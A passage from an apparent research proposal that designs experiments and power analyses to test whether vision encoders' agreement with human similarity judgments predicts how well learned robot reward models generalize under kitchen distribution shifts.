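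### Agreement on three sets of items

The first score uses general photographs, for which the THINGS collection supplies millions of odd-one-out choices. For the second, people pick the odd one out of three images from the simulated kitchens, without knowing that a robot is involved. Some of these triplets should mix the original kitchen with the changed ones, since Wynn and colleagues found that agreement on pairs of one known and one unseen action predicted reward best.

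The third score covers what the reward depends on. Its judges know that the owner wants cups moved one at a time, so they should match two clips that each show one cup moving, even if the cups are on opposite sides of the counter. These judges must not be the people who supply preferences, and their clips must not appear in the training or test comparisons. Otherwise the score would partly include the outcome it is meant to predict.

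Each agreement score should use enough triplets to distinguish the encoders. With 200 triplets, a 60% agreement score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is as large as many differences between encoders. With 2,000 triplets, the standard error is 1.1 points. The team should also compute agreement from the layer that feeds the reward head, because agreement can differ between layers of the same network. If the team prefers to use each encoder's best layer, it can follow Mehta and Bonner, who chose the layer on one set of images and reported agreement on another.

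A team that used a single item set could be misled. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested whether language models' scores on commonsense benchmarks predicted their performance on other tasks. Scores on one benchmark, WinoGrande, had a rank correlation of 0.88 with scores on a test of reasoning about false beliefs, but the correlation was only 0.35 for a paraphrased version of WinoGrande.

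Before predicting anything, the team should check how the scores relate to one another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) groups 56 benchmarks by the concept they are meant to measure, then tests whether scores converge within a group and differ between groups. In this study, agreement with people on general photographs should correlate more strongly with agreement on kitchen images than with ImageNet accuracy or model size. If it does not, agreement with people may not be a single property, and there is already some reason to doubt that it is. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained encoders with AligNet to match people's broad judgments about objects, the encoders' agreement with people about small distorted patches of images hardly changed, though that test used the networks' early layers.

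### The same head and the same comparisons

The team writes 12 intended rewards in advance, six in each of two simulators. Half should depend on features people notice when casually comparing pictures, such as the kind of object, and half on features they barely notice, such as fullness or how many cups are moving. A pilot study can sort the rewards by measuring how much each feature affects casual similarity judgments.

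A program answers preference comparisons according to each reward and gets 10% of them wrong, to imitate the mistakes of real owners. Every encoder receives the same comparisons, in sets of 25, 100, 400 and 1,600, with five different sets of each size. In theory, agreement reduces the amount of data needed, so its advantage should be largest with 25 comparisons and shrink as the sets grow. Kornblith and colleagues saw pretraining lose its advantage in this way when a network trained from scratch caught up with a pretrained one after 1,600 labelled photographs of aircraft.

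The encoder stays frozen, because tuning it would change the agreement the team measured. The main reward head is linear, and the team fits it with the Bradley–Terry model. Encoders differ in how many features they have and how large the values are, so the team should scale every encoder's feature vectors to the same average length. It should also choose the penalty on large weights separately for each encoder, using only comparisons from the original kitchen. Reducing every encoder to the same number of features to make the comparison fairer could discard information about fullness, because the usual method keeps only the directions in which images vary most.

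The team trains 21,600 heads, covering 90 encoders, 12 rewards, four sizes and five sets. This takes little compute because each head is a linear model on stored features. The team can also score a reward that measures closeness to a video the owner liked, because Hu and colleagues found that the best encoders for such rewards differ from the best for policies.

### One change at a time

The intended reward stays the same in every test, while the kitchen or the robot changes in one respect.

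| Shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | lighting, colour and texture of the counter | objects, layout, robot |
| Distractors | one, three or nine stray objects appear | cups, lighting, robot |
| Robot body | a different arm does the job | cups, counter, lighting |
| New objects | glasses and tumblers replace the mugs | counter, lighting, robot |
| Broken correlation | a coincidence in the training comparisons reverses | everything else |

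The study includes new objects to give general agreement with human judgments a fair test, because a human-like sense of what resembles a mug should help most when no mugs are present.

Breaking a correlation between training and test tests whether a reward head relies on a shortcut. For example, the better clip might show more of the white counter in 90% of training comparisons but only 10% of test comparisons. A head that rewards visible counter would then match the intended reward on 90% of comparisons before the change and 10% after it. A head that counts the moving cups imperfectly might score 90% on both, so accuracy in the original kitchen would not distinguish the two heads.

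*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of more than 3,000 models on familiar and changed data. For many shifts, accuracy on familiar data almost determined accuracy on changed data. It explained 99.7% of the variance in accuracy on a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, and 98.4% on satellite photographs from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of data changed both accuracies but not the relationship between them. For shifts like these, agreement with human judgments can add almost nothing to what accuracy on familiar data already predicts. Averaging results across shifts would hide such cases.

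Under other shifts, accuracy on familiar data explained much less of the variation in accuracy on new data. Among models that detected tumours with 95% accuracy in images from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels and irrelevant features can even cause models that do better on familiar data to do worse on changed data. A head trained on a few hundred comparisons, some of them wrong, and on features that include much irrelevant detail seems likely to meet these conditions. An encoder's agreement with human judgments may therefore help predict success under the kitchen's shifts, but the team will know how much it could add only after measuring how well success at home predicts success elsewhere.

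### Scoring the reward and the policy

In each setting, the team first measures the learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons and its rank correlation with the intended reward. It then trains a policy on the learned reward and runs the policy 100 times. The main outcome is the share of runs that succeed under the intended reward. The team chooses this outcome in advance so that it can't later pick whichever measure gives the best result.

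The policies should receive the objects' true positions, as in Tian and colleagues' simulations, so that the encoder affects behaviour only through the reward. The team also trains policies on the intended reward to see how much success is possible in each setting. It then scores both kinds of policy with the learned reward to tell whether a failure comes from a bad reward or from training that didn't find high-reward behaviour.

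If the team trains policies only on the 100-comparison rewards, with one policy for each combination of encoder, intended reward and setting, it needs 90 × 12 × 6 = 6,480 policies. Training them would take far more resources than any other part of the study. A team without those resources could instead use each reward to pick the best of 20 recorded behaviours, which is a weaker test.

### Fine-tuning the same backbone

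To test whether agreement with human judgments causes better rewards, the team adds an experiment with 15 encoders, called backbones, each from a different family. The team fine-tunes each backbone in four ways and trains the same rewards on every version.

The main version learns from people's odd-one-out choices about general photographs. A second version sees the same triplets with the answers shuffled, so the images and the amount of training are the same but the judgments carry no information. A third learns from the choices of a strong network that has not been fitted to human choices, like AligNet's control. The fourth learns from the choices of people who saw kitchen images and knew what the owner wanted. All four use the same penalty for moving away from the original features, a penalty gLocal needed to preserve fine detail.

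The study needs to compare encoders trained on true and shuffled judgments, but that comparison isn't enough. Training on random answers can damage an encoder, so the one trained on true judgments could win just by avoiding that damage. Comparing both with the original encoder would check for this. The comparison with the strong network is more informative, because AligNet's students gained most of their few-shot improvement without human judgments.

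The team can use few backbones because it compares each one with itself. Suppose true judgments raise success by an average of 4 percentage points over the strong network's choices, with a standard deviation of 5 points across backbones. The average gain is then 0.8 standard deviations, and 15 backbones give an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. Detecting a gain of 0.5 standard deviations with the same probability would take 34 backbones, and detecting a gain of 1 standard deviation would take 10. The 60 fine-tuned encoders add 4,320 policies to the total.

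Mehta and Bonner's networks complement this experiment because their training raises agreement without using similarity judgments. If both methods of raising agreement improved rewards, agreement itself would be the most likely cause. If only the fine-tuning improved them, the benefit would probably come from something else in the human judgments.

### The analysis

The team should analyse success rates as log odds, as Kornblith and colleagues did, because a gain of one percentage point means more at 99% than at 50%. On this scale, going from 50% to 60% is the same improvement as going from 90% to about 93%, since both multiply the odds of success by 1.5. Some policies will never succeed, which gives log odds of minus infinity, so the model should be fitted to the counts of successes. It has this form:

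log odds of success after the shift = β₀ + β₁·(home success) + β₂·(ImageNet accuracy) + β₃·(log of model size) + β₄·(family's average agreement) + β₅·(encoder's difference from that average) + family effect + task effect

Home success is the log odds of success for the same encoder and reward in the original kitchen. Suppose the line relating home success to shifted success predicts that an encoder will succeed 70% of the time in a dim kitchen, but the encoder succeeds 78% of the time. The model estimates whether agreement predicts differences like this.

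The family and task effects are random effects, meaning that each family and each of the 12 rewards gets its own adjustment, which the model treats as a draw from a bell curve. Without the family effects, the model would treat three sizes of DINOv2 as independent evidence. Agreement can look helpful across families but harmful within each one, so the model separates a family's average agreement from the differences within that family. An engineer choosing between two sizes of one encoder needs β₅, while one choosing between unrelated encoders needs both coefficients.

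If agreement makes a reward better at home and the improvement carries over, a model that includes home success will estimate no effect of agreement, because home success already accounts for the improvement. The team should therefore fit the model with and without home success. The model without it estimates the total benefit of choosing an encoder by agreement, while the model with it estimates what agreement adds to the information from a test in the owner's kitchen.

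The next step is to measure how much more variance the model explains when agreement is added. If the other variables explain 60% of the variance and adding agreement raises this to 64%, agreement explains a tenth of the variance they left unexplained. Its partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after allowing for the other variables, is then about 0.32. Detecting a correlation of that size takes about 80 independent encoders.

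To test predictive validity, the team fits the model to 29 families, predicts results for the encoders in the remaining one, and repeats this until it has left out every family once. Gevers and Daelemans did this with 23 language models from six families. Model size and general benchmark scores alone predicted false-belief test scores worse than guessing the average (R² = −0.28). Adding commonsense scores raised R² to 0.48. On a test of tracking physical changes through a story, R² rose from 0.04 to 0.45. But every predictive model they tried for sarcasm had a negative R², and none of the partial correlations remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. Gevers and Daelemans attribute part of the conflict between the two analyses to having too few language models for so many controls, and they interpret the analyses together.

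The study should run the same analysis on other predictors, including how accurately a linear model predicts object positions from the encoder's features, how much attention overlaps with object outlines, and nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) suggests predicting performance under shift from how often networks agree with each other, which requires no human judgments. For rewards, the equivalent would be how often heads on different encoders prefer the same clip in the changed kitchen. The encoders should be unrelated, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with a shared starting point also share mistakes.

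Similarity to other networks could also explain an apparent benefit of agreement with people. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026) found that vision models' similarity to human brain recordings, their similarity to each other and their ability to generalize all rose together. An encoder might resemble people because it resembles the best encoders. The team can test this by including each encoder's similarity to the best-performing encoder as a variable in the statistical model.

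The best predictor may still depend on the choice of encoders and tasks. Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022), in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, compared scores that predict which pretrained network will suit a new task. They built 715,000 versions of the comparison by varying the pool of networks, the target data and the measure of success, and small variations changed which score won. For example, the GBC score beat the H-score whenever the target was a collection of street scenes, but lost on a more general collection of scenes. The robot study should therefore repeat its analysis on many random subsets of encoders and rewards, and report how often agreement is the best predictor.

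The study should also report how well the encoder with the highest agreement performs compared with the best encoder, since an engineer will use only one. If the encoder with the highest agreement gives 58% success and the best gives 65%, choosing by agreement achieves 89% of the best available success rate. The correlation can be fairly high even when the encoders ranked highest by agreement are poor choices. In Gevers and Daelemans' study, the average overlap between the top three models on a commonsense benchmark and the top three on a downstream task was never above 0.25, where sharing one model of the three gives 0.2.

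### How many encoders

The number of independent encoders needed to detect a correlation *r* with 80% power at the 5% level is approximately

n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(r))², where artanh(r) = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

Here 1.96 is the cutoff for significance at the 5% level, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of passing it. Their sum is 2.80. For r = 0.3, artanh(r) is 0.3095, and 2.80 / 0.3095 is about 9.05, which squares to about 82. Adding 3 gives 85 encoders. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 would take about 29.

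The same formula gives the smallest correlation that a study of a given size is likely to detect.

| Study | Models compared | Smallest correlation with 80% power, if the models are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Colin and colleagues | 6 | 0.92 |
| *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* | 9 | 0.82 |
| Burns and colleagues | 15 | 0.67 |
| Wynn and colleagues | 20 | 0.59 |
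| Gevers and Daelemans | 23 | 0.56 |
| Sucholutsky and Griffiths | 491 | 0.13 |

With nine encoders, an observed correlation of 0.67 is just large enough to be statistically significant, but if the true correlation were 0.67, a study of that size would get a significant result only about half the time. Even with 15 encoders, a non-significant result is weak evidence against a true correlation of 0.3 or 0.4.

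The models in these studies are not independent, so the real detection limits are higher. The usual correction divides the number of encoders by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of encoders per family and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that lies between families rather than within them. If Sucholutsky and Griffiths' 491 models came in families of ten with an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the divisor would be 5.5, and they would count as about 89 independent models. The smallest detectable correlation would be 0.29 instead of 0.13.

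This correction assumes that all members of a family agree with people to the same degree. If agreement also varies within families, with its own intraclass correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3.25, and the 491 models count as about 151. So 89 is a cautious figure under those assumptions, and the team can replace it after measuring both intraclass correlations in a pilot.

Adding encoder families helps more than adding members to each family. The table shows how many of each are needed to match 85 independent encoders, using the cautious correction and an intraclass correlation of 0.5.

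| Encoders per family | Independent encoders each family is worth | Families needed | Encoders in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 85 | 85 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 64 | 128 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 57 | 171 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 47 | 470 |

The proposed study would use three encoders from each of 30 families. One encoder per family would be the most efficient choice, but the team could not then compare encoders within a family. The study is limited to 30 families because even 57 distinct ones may be hard to find. Its 90 encoders are equivalent to 45 independent ones under the cautious correction, or 60 if agreement varies within families. After allowing for the three other variables in the model, the smallest partial correlation the study could detect is 0.36 to 0.42.

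The study would probably miss a correlation of 0.3, but a correlation that weak would help an engineer little. If someone picks two encoders at random and uses the one that agrees more with people, it gives the better reward about 60% of the time when the correlation is 0.3 and 64% when it is 0.42, compared with 50% by chance.

Noise in the policies further increases the number of encoders needed. Suppose that real differences between encoders account for only 30% of the variance in the success of single policies, and the rest comes from luck in training and peculiarities of the task. A true correlation of 0.3 would then be measured as 0.16, and detecting it would take about 288 independent encoders. Averaging over the 12 rewards raises the encoders' share of the variance to 84% and lowers the requirement to about 102 encoders. This is why the design has 12 rewards with one policy each, rather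 than three rewards with four policies each.

The team also has to limit the number of tests, because three agreement scores and five shifts make 15 combinations. If each had to pass a threshold 15 times stricter, detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take about 152 independent encoders rather than 85. The team should instead name one main test before it starts, such as whether agreement on kitchen images improves predictions for left-out families across all five shifts, and treat the rest as exploratory.

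### A check with real owners

The last stage needs people because the team wrote the simulated owner's preference itself. The team picks two encoders that did equally well in the original kitchen but differ widely in how much they agree with human judgments. Forty participants each compare 50 pairs of clips from the original kitchen based on their own preferences. The team trains a head on each encoder for every participant, and the participants then compare 50 pairs from a changed kitchen.

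If both heads are right about 70% of the time, this is enough to detect a difference of about 4 percentage points, or somewhat more if people differ in which encoder suits them. Participants should decide for themselves what they care about, unlike in SIRL, where the experimenters told participants what to prefer. Some will care about things that none of the 12 written rewards covers, and the result will show whether the simulation findings hold for them too.

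### Results that would favour each view

The three views predict different results, most clearly for rewards that depend on things people barely notice.

| Test | General agreement matters | Only reward-relevant features matter | Reading the scene matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best predictor for left-out families | agreement on general photographs | agreement on reward-relevant triplets | accuracy in reading object positions |
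| Shift with the largest benefit | new objects | broken correlation | appearance and distractors |
| Rewards on barely noticed features | gain about as much as other rewards | gain only from judgments made for the owner's purpose | gain if the encoder can read the feature |
| Fine-tuning on general judgments | beats the strong network's choices | little gain, or a loss on barely noticed features | no better than the strong network's choices |
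| Eight-class encoders | better rewards than their 1,000-class twins | worse rewards on barely noticed features | worse wherever fine detail is missing |

General agreement would have the strongest support if its benefit appeared both in the predictions for left-out families and in the fine-tuning experiment. If the predictions succeeded but fine-tuning on true judgments did no better than copying a strong network, agreement would help identify good encoders but would not be a reason to collect more judgments. Fine-tuning might instead help every backbone while agreement failed to rank unrelated encoders, because differences in training data and design outweighed it. In that case, an engineer should fine-tune whichever encoder does best on other grounds.

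A high correlation for the third agreement score would not be enough to support the case for reward-relevant features, because that score is close to the outcome by design. Stronger support would come from finding that the best encoder changes from one reward to another, and that encoders tuned for the owner's purpose beat those tuned on general judgments, both on new clips and after the correlation is broken. If that benefit disappeared when the correlation was reversed, tuning would only have taught the encoder features specific to the owner's kitchen.

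The study would support the view that reading the scene matters most if the linear model's accuracy in reading object positions predicted success and agreement with human judgments did not improve the prediction. That result would apply mainly to rewards that depend on positions. It could extend to fullness only if the linear model also had to read fullness.

Home success may also predict generalization so well that no other score improves the prediction, as with many of the shifts that Miller and colleagues studied. Engineers could then choose an encoder by training a reward on each candidate and testing it in the owner's kitchen, without collecting any similarity judgments. But this would hold only for the kinds of shift in the study, and the broken correlation is the most likely exception.
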